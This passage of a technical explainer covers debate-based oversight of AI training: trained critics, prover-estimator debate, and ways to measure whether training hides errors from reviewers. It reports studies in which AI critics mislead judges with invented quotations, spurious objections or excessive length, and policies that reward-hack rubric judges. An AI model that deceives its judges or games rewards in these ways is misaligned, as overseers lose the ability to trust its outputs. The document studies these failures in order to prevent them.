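Kenton and colleagues found signs of this effect. They usually prompted the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but it went from conceding often early in training to rarely doing so later. Prompting it to make the strongest case against every solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward had overridden the instructions. In a separate experiment, they trained the critic on true labels to classify solutions as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, so the model could recognise many of the errors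 in solutions from a similar model.

Sharing weights can help because the critic can also use anything the policy learns about mathematics. A fixed critic would fall further behind as the policy improved. In preliminary runs with fixed critics, debate did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse, which the researchers take as evidence that the critic must be trained too.

However, in an experiment by Gould and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy but optimizing the critic added little. The experiment imitated training by drawing many samples and keeping the best, which can only select critiques the model already produces. Full training can teach it new ones, so the two results may be compatible.

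Opposing incentives train the critic to use its knowledge, but they don't add knowledge that the model lacks. Kenton and colleagues did not train a critic with separate weights alongside the policy, so their results don't show how much the critic's similarity to the policy hurt performance.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the reward does little to train the policy to be correct.

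Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic could still reason privately at any length. They think a critic in this kind of training will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. The restriction has a drawback, since some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

Even with the limit, the critic fell short of its designers' hopes. It pointed out skipped steps and unsupported claims, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems and demanded rejection in bold type and capital letters. The blog post compares the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. On this view, the critic is allowed to mislead the judge as long as the policy learns to write correct solutions, because the developer discards the critic after training.

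The team also tested whether a longer debate would help more when the judge could not solve the problems itself. They weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then produced made-up quotations and false claims that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the policy reply to the critique raised accuracy nearly to the level the stronger judge had reached with a single critique. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

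Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to classify solutions itself, so convincing the judge of the truth was harder than finding it. In the equation above, a critic can lower a and still do little good if d stays high.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran in 2026, with a different outcome. They also trained a policy and a critic on maths with a weaker AI judge. The policy became more accurate, but the judge's verdicts got worse because the critic learned to mislead it with spurious objections.

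Those two results can occur together because training only needs the judge to approve correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's harsh objections reduce these figures to 40% and 5%. If 80% of the answers are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 86% to 51%. But a correct answer is now eight times as likely to pass as a wrong one, compared with three times before, so training still strongly favors correct answers. These numbers are invented, but they show how a judge's verdicts can get worse without making the policy worse.

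Spurious objections would do more harm if the critic raised them mostly against one kind of correct answer, such as the longer programs that resolve symbolic links.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the starting conditions. Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve most of its problems, and their judge could already assess most of the solutions, so they limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it can get more reward by inventing them. The DeepMind team used harder problems, more capable models and strict word limits. Because the setups differed in so many ways, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

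### Whether a critic would help human judges

An AI judge that favours length and capital letters may be a poor substitute for a careful person, though people have weaknesses too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on statements about scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

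Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had to defend one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for one statement and the judge could question it.

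| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single AI advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The AI judges in this table had no beliefs assigned to them. Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 and significantly harmed Gemma, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. People who heard a debate improved significantly, but they had started lower than those who heard a single advocate, so they had more room to improve. They still chose the false statement 42% of the time.

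The result is more encouraging than that of Jain and colleagues, whose fact-checkers did no better after reading two opposing AI arguments. Shorter turns and a real exchange may have helped, but the tasks also differed.

Neither study trained its debaters against the people judging them. Carro and colleagues note that their results describe average debates, not the worst that a debater could learn to produce. A critic trained on thousands of human verdicts might learn to sway people with something superficial, perhaps a confident tone or an appeal to expertise, much as capital letters can sway AI judges. It is unknown whether people would resist this better than AI judges do.

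*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured whether adding a critic made reward labels more accurate for programs and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged the answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The study used only AI judges and did not train any models.

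The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the answer itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Change in score with the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
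| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic cut the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its false-alarm rate. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking the answer. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and with a simpler prompt the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points.

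Human reviewers face the same two conditions. People in the experiments on X-rays and fact-checking relied too heavily on assistance, much like the judges who stopped checking. A critic gives a busy reviewer something to verify when it points to a specific line or supplies an input that breaks the program.

Nearly all the benefit to the labels in this study came from the first critique, with almost none from later exchanges between proposer and critic. Elasky and colleagues caution that the later exchanges might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

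People are also too slow to judge every answer in a training run. The DeepMind team expects AI judges to do most of the judging, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. Blind spots that only the AI judge has would then affect training too, even if human judges could have resisted the critic.

### Flaws that neither copy can find

The symbolic-link hole shows the simplest limit of a trained critic. If the model has never learned that links can redirect a path, its critic cannot object to the hole, however large the reward for doing so. Training helps only if the critic sometimes finds the right objection and the judge accepts it. Otherwise, code with the hole keeps earning reward, as it would with a fixed critic.

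A second limit applies even when the critic knows the conclusion is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people played both debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number set as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some chosen value and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without learning something about the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting each range, nearly every part the judge checks will be correct.

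Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments for difficult conclusions could look much like dishonest ones with too many steps to check. A judge who distrusted all such arguments would therefore distrust honest ones too. If an argument has 200 steps and one is wrong, checking ten at random finds the flaw only 5% of the time. And a critic could claim that there must be a flaw somewhere even if the argument is sound.

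In training, this could favour long, elaborate outputs that reviewers cannot take apart, because mistakes that are difficult to locate would keep their reward.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a contest in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks one and commits to whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats on that smaller claim until a person can judge the result directly. At this last step the prover's reward is

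direction × (human verdict − estimated probability)

where the direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. The estimator receives the negative of this reward. Earlier steps have similar rewards for exposing inconsistencies between the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose an argument rests on four claims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 75% chance of being true while still considering the whole argument false. If the prover picks a claim at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the other time, so its average reward is zero. The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both models, whereas in ordinary debate this would have protected the argument.

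The protocol protects against false arguments but may reject some true ones. An honest prover can win only if it knows the answers to the smaller claims and its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 20 steps, a single wrong step breaks the argument, so ρ is 20.

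Their main theorem shows that an honest prover can win with a stable argument, and that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that limits that prover's reward without needing vastly more computation. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step, so that number has to stay small. The proof in the July 2026 version uses a corrected definition of stability, after the researchers found an error in an earlier one.

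The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will produce one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the prover and the estimator on questions about long passages, using Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover hardly learned to exploit the estimator's mistakes. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim.

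Guan and Hou see a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through gradient-based training. Their models were small and their debates were shallow, so more capable models might do better. They also did not test arguments with hidden flaws, which leaves the protocol's main purpose untested in practice.

Prover-estimator debate does not remove the first limit. If both models and the human judge overlook symbolic links, the estimator will confidently rate the code as safe and the judge will agree.

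### Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes

As the policy changes, developers can also ask people to review its latest outputs and then update the reward model. Elasky and colleagues note that developers usually collect human labels in advance, so the labels increasingly describe outputs that the policy no longer produces. Fresh labels fix this mismatch but do not correct the team's mistakes.

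In the hard task from the worked example, 54.6% of the policy's outputs are correct after one round of training, and 22.3% contain an error that the team usually accepts. Suppose this policy goes through a second round at the same training strength (b = 0.25). The team labels the new outputs with either the same assistant or a critic that has learned to expose some of the errors the team used to miss, which cuts the team's approval of those errors from 90% to 20%.

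| Second round | Correct | Errors the team usually rejects | Errors the team usually accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels, same assistant | 73.7% | 1.6% | 24.7% |
| Critic exposes four fifths of the missed errors | 90.6% | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Critic exposes all of them | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0% |

Fresh labels from the same team improve accuracy, but the undetected errors still become slightly more common. In the middle row, they make up 6.1% of outputs, up from 4.5% after the first round and 1% before any training. A critic that finds most of the errors the team missed can greatly improve the policy, even though training still makes the rest more common.

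Real reviewers may do better than the first row suggests if they grow suspicious of recurring errors. Kenton and colleagues expect a trained critic to remain useful longer than regular updates to a reward model, because the critic draws on the policy's growing ability, but they did not compare the two methods.

Unlike a critic that shares the policy's weights, human labels can bring in knowledge that the model lacks. A security expert who discovers the symbolic-link hole can label examples of it, and a critic trained on those labels could then look for the same flaw in programs the expert never sees. A few reviews by someone outside the usual team could add more of this knowledge than thousands of new labels from within it.

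## Measuring whether training has moved errors out of view

Experts outside the team can also measure how training has changed the errors the team misses. They need to check outputs from at least two *checkpoints*, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training.

### Why the miss rate can mislead

A miss rate is an average over the errors the policy currently makes, so a rate measured on the starting policy becomes outdated as training changes the mix of errors. On the hard task in the worked example, the miss rate rises from 24% to 54% even though the team is no less careful.

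But a higher miss rate does not prove that training did harm. In the "concentration only" example from the first section, the miss rate triples from 20% to 60% because the policy has stopped making 200 errors that the team would have caught. The team still approves 60 wrong outputs in every 1,000, as it did before. That count is the more useful measure:

approved wrong outputs per 1,000 = 1,000 × share of outputs that are wrong × miss rate

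This measure stays at 60 under concentration alone and rises to 90 in the example with mild amplification. Lyu and colleagues tracked a version of it every ten steps for each pattern of empty answer. They counted only the rise since the start of training, to avoid attributing to training the errors that the judge already accepted.

The count can still change little when the kind of error changes a lot. On the hard task it rises only from 215 to 247, even though jointly missed errors more than quadruple. Having three separate teams review each output would make this shift easier to detect. If their verdicts are independent within each kind of error, all three approve an obvious error 0.8% of the time and a jointly missed one 73% of the time. The number of wrong outputs that all three approve would then rise from 43 to 164 per 1,000.

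Wen and colleagues used another measure, the miss rate on problems that both checkpoints get wrong, which excludes problems that training has fixed. Suppose the starting policy also made the 100 errors that remain in the concentration example. The miss rate on those problems is then 60% both before and after training. With mild amplification, 130 errors remain. If 30 of them are hidden errors that replaced visible ones on the same problems, the miss rate on those 130 problems rises from 46% to 69%.

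The two measures are most informative together:

| Approved wrong outputs per 1,000 | Miss rate on problems both get wrong | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or lower | Flat | Training removed errors the team could see |
| Higher | Higher | Undetected errors replaced visible ones on the same problems |
| Higher | Flat | Undetected errors appeared on problems the policy used to get right |
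| Lower | Higher | The remaining errors are harder to spot, but fewer get through |

### An experiment with four policies

Testing the full hypothesis would take more than the two policies that McAleese and colleagues wanted to compare. It would take four, all trained from the same starting policy on the same prompts, with the same limit on drift. Their rewards would come from:

- reviewers without an assistant
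- reviewers with an assistant from the policy's own family
- reviewers with an assistant from another family
- a ground-truth check

The last is a control, like the one Wen and colleagues used, in which the model is trained with a faultless reward. If undetected errors become just as common there, rewarding approval is not the cause.

The two assistants should be equally skilled, so that differences in skill aren't mistaken for effects of likeness. Researchers should match them on how well they catch errors made by an unrelated model, because matching them on the policy's own errors would remove the difference the experiment is meant to measure.

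New reviewers, who supplied none of the training labels, would then judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Each policy's outputs should go to all three kinds of team. If training fits errors to particular reviewers, the policy trained with the same-family assistant should mislead teams using that assistant more than the other teams. If it misleads all teams equally, its errors have become harder to find in general.

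Both sets of reviewers also need to pass the same screening. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, then dropped ten from each group after a trial, including some who had agreed blindly with the model or written careless tests. A team screened this way will miss fewer errors than an unscreened one, regardless of how training changes the model's errors.

Experts with reference solutions and no time limit would check a random sample of the outputs without seeing the team's verdicts. For maths problems, an answer key can replace the experts and takes almost no effort to use, as in Zhou's hidden check. Gorbett and colleagues' label-free bound is no substitute for these checks because it misses errors that judges make consistently.

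Each reward also needs several training runs. Among four of Wang's runs with the same policy and AI judge, one reached a set level of exploitation after 51 steps and another had not reached it after 150.

### What the expert checks would cost

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in the miss rate from p₁ to p₂, and m is the average of the two. The number of wrong outputs they need from each checkpoint is

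n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% *power*). For a rise from 20% to 30%, n is 293. Experts don't know in advance which outputs are wrong, so if 15% are, they have to check about 1,950 outputs per checkpoint to find 293 wrong ones. At half an hour each, this takes about 980 hours. The experiment has five checkpoints, counting the shared starting policy, so a single run of each reward requires about 4,900 hours of checking, or well over two years of full-time work for one person.

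Smaller effects require much larger samples. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 wrong outputs per checkpoint. The sample must also be larger if each reviewer's verdicts are correlated. If each reviewer judges 20 wrong outputs and the correlation between verdicts from the same reviewer is 0.05, those 20 verdicts carry about as much information as ten independent ones, so the required sample nearly doubles.

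Harder tasks need fewer checks because more of the outputs are wrong. When 45% are wrong, about 650 checks per checkpoint are enough, which takes 330 hours. Amplification is also most likely on hard tasks, so it makes sense to start with them, though a rise there would be little evidence of a rise on easy tasks.

Wen and colleagues kept their sample small by choosing problems with known answers. They drew 100 problems that both checkpoints got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 on which they differed, then reweighted the results to represent all problems. About 100 wrong answers per checkpoint are enough to reliably detect a 20-point rise from a starting miss rate near 40%, which is roughly what they found, but probably too few to detect a five-point rise.

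### Checking only what the team approved

Rejected outputs add nothing to the count of approved errors, so experts can skip them if only that count matters. In the example with 15% wrong outputs, a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% increases approved errors from 30 to 45 per 1,000 outputs. Detecting that increase in a random sample of all outputs takes about 2,500 checks per checkpoint. This is more than detecting the change in the miss rate takes, because the total number of errors also varies by chance. If the team wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, it approves about 84% of all outputs. Checking only those reduces the number of checks to about 2,100, which saves 200 hours per checkpoint.

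The saving is roughly the share of outputs that the team rejects. On the hard task, it would be 69% before training and 23% afterwards, because the team approves far more outputs after training.

A sample of approved outputs cannot give the miss rate, because it leaves out the wrong outputs that the team caught. If the team approves 760 of 1,000 outputs and 60 of the approved ones are wrong, the miss rate could be anywhere from 20%, if every rejected output was wrong, to 100%, if every rejected output was correct. The sample therefore can't show whether errors have become more concentrated in the blind spot. It also can't show whether the assistant has started objecting to correct work, which in the worked example was enough to make training favour undetected errors. Checking one in five rejected outputs as well, and counting each five times, would give a rough answer to both questions with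 much less checking than a full sample.

### When to stop training

No developer can use 980 hours of expert time every few training steps. Recent studies have used stronger AI judges instead, mostly to audit training on *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a cheaper AI judge checks. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the training judge's score is bound to rise, so the rise is uninformative.

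In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a policy every 20 steps with both its training judge and a stronger judge that came from another model family and cost 20 times as much. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen below that level by step 600, while the training judge's score kept climbing, to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not produce this divergence, but the researchers acknowledge that a bias that grows as the policy changes could.

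*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a panel of three leading models to audit criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With a weak training judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

They also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of each run, so it never indicated when to stop training.

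However, an auditor that uses the training criteria can share the faults of those criteria. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the starting one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate. For policies trained on a team's verdicts, AI auditors could suggest which checkpoints to examine, but human experts should confirm the result because the auditors may share the assistant's blind spots.

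A rising miss rate is not by itself a good reason to stop training. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge was substantially fooled before accuracy on the training samples peaked, although much of the later gain in the runs Wang checked came from the policy giving its preferred answer more consistently. It is better to weigh the benefit of another round against its harm. If the round adds 15 correct outputs and 6 approved errors per 1,000 outputs, it is worth doing only if one undetected error does less harm than 2.5 correct outputs do good. That may be true for draft emails but probably not for code that controls access to files.

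Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can't show when the errors began to increase, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Storing outputs from every checkpoint is cheap and lets experts check them later. If the last of 16 checkpoints is worse than the first and the increase happened only once, experts can locate it in about four more audits by checking the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the increase, and so on.

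### Where to spend expert hours

Experts learn most from checking outputs where undetected errors are common, usually those involving hard prompts or kinds of error with high exposure. Suppose a fifth of approved outputs answer hard prompts and 20% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. Splitting the checks evenly between the two groups, then weighting the results by each group's share of approved outputs, estimates the overall error rate as precisely as a simple random sample with 44% fewer checks.

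The easy group still needs half of the experts' checks. If experts looked only where somebody suspected a problem, they would miss the errors that nobody suspects. An assistant's warnings are a particularly bad guide because the assistant didn't flag most of these errors.

Early audits may also help direct later ones. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by why the judge had failed, and the mix of reasons hardly changed during training. In about a third of cases, the requirement had several parts and the answer met only some of them. These were AI judges, though, and human teams may adapt.

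### How a held-out check wears out

Choosing the checkpoint with the best audit result makes that checkpoint look better than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true rate of 40 approved errors per 1,000 outputs, and experts check 1,950 outputs from each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 33 per 1,000 on average, by chance. Auditing a fresh sample from the chosen checkpoint would correct this. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a gain of 0.039 as measured by its training judge and 0.023 as measured by an independent judge that graded fresh answers. It cautions that even the second figure does not confirm how much the selected checkpoint improved.

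The problem grows when developers reuse one set of examples many times. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that repeatedly proposed changes to a classification program and kept those that scored better on a fixed set. Under the methods it compared, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Some scored better by luck, and others had adapted to that particular set through earlier feedback.

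Their remedy discloses only whether each change is accepted and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. In their tests, it accepted no false improvements. If a developer submitted one checkpoint at a time and allowed an overall error risk of 5%, the risk allowed for the tenth comparison, after two acceptances, would be only about one in a million. Detecting the same improvement would then take about four times as many checks as a single comparison would.

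Ordinary reuse of a test set may do less damage than this suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting to reused test sets. One explanation is that entrants respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far. But Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection can weaken when feedback covers many criteria. Telling a developer which kinds of errors the reviewers approved would help fix them, but it could also make the audit unreliable after fewer uses than reporting only the total.

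Training against a check makes it less reliable than selecting with it does. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that picking among finished models is closer to random search than to gradient descent, so it overfits much less. The blogger nostalgebraist is more sceptical of repeated selection. If a developer keeps adjusting training until a model passes most of its tests, the released model will pass them whether or not it has the property they were meant to measure.

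Some developers deliberately feed their audits back into training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using audits to repair training tasks, while a separate AI grader removes the reward from confirmed cases of reward hacking. This is a sensible way to remove known faults. The logged share of confirmed cases stayed below 2%, but it would also have stayed low if the policy had moved to faults that the grader could not recognise.

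A developer can use one audit to guide development and keep another for a final test, much as Anthropic separates the benchmarks that an automated researcher tries to improve from those held out for testing. The final set has to be large enough that one case doesn't change the result much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes held-out sets of four to eight cases, in which a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

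New prompts prevent overfitting to particular examples, but they don't help the experts find kinds of errors they would otherwise miss. If experts label the symbolic-link hole and training removes it, the same experts will find fewer errors in any new sample, including one full of flaws they don't know about. The final test needs different experts as well as new prompts, and preferably a different method, such as trying to break into the folder instead of reading the code.
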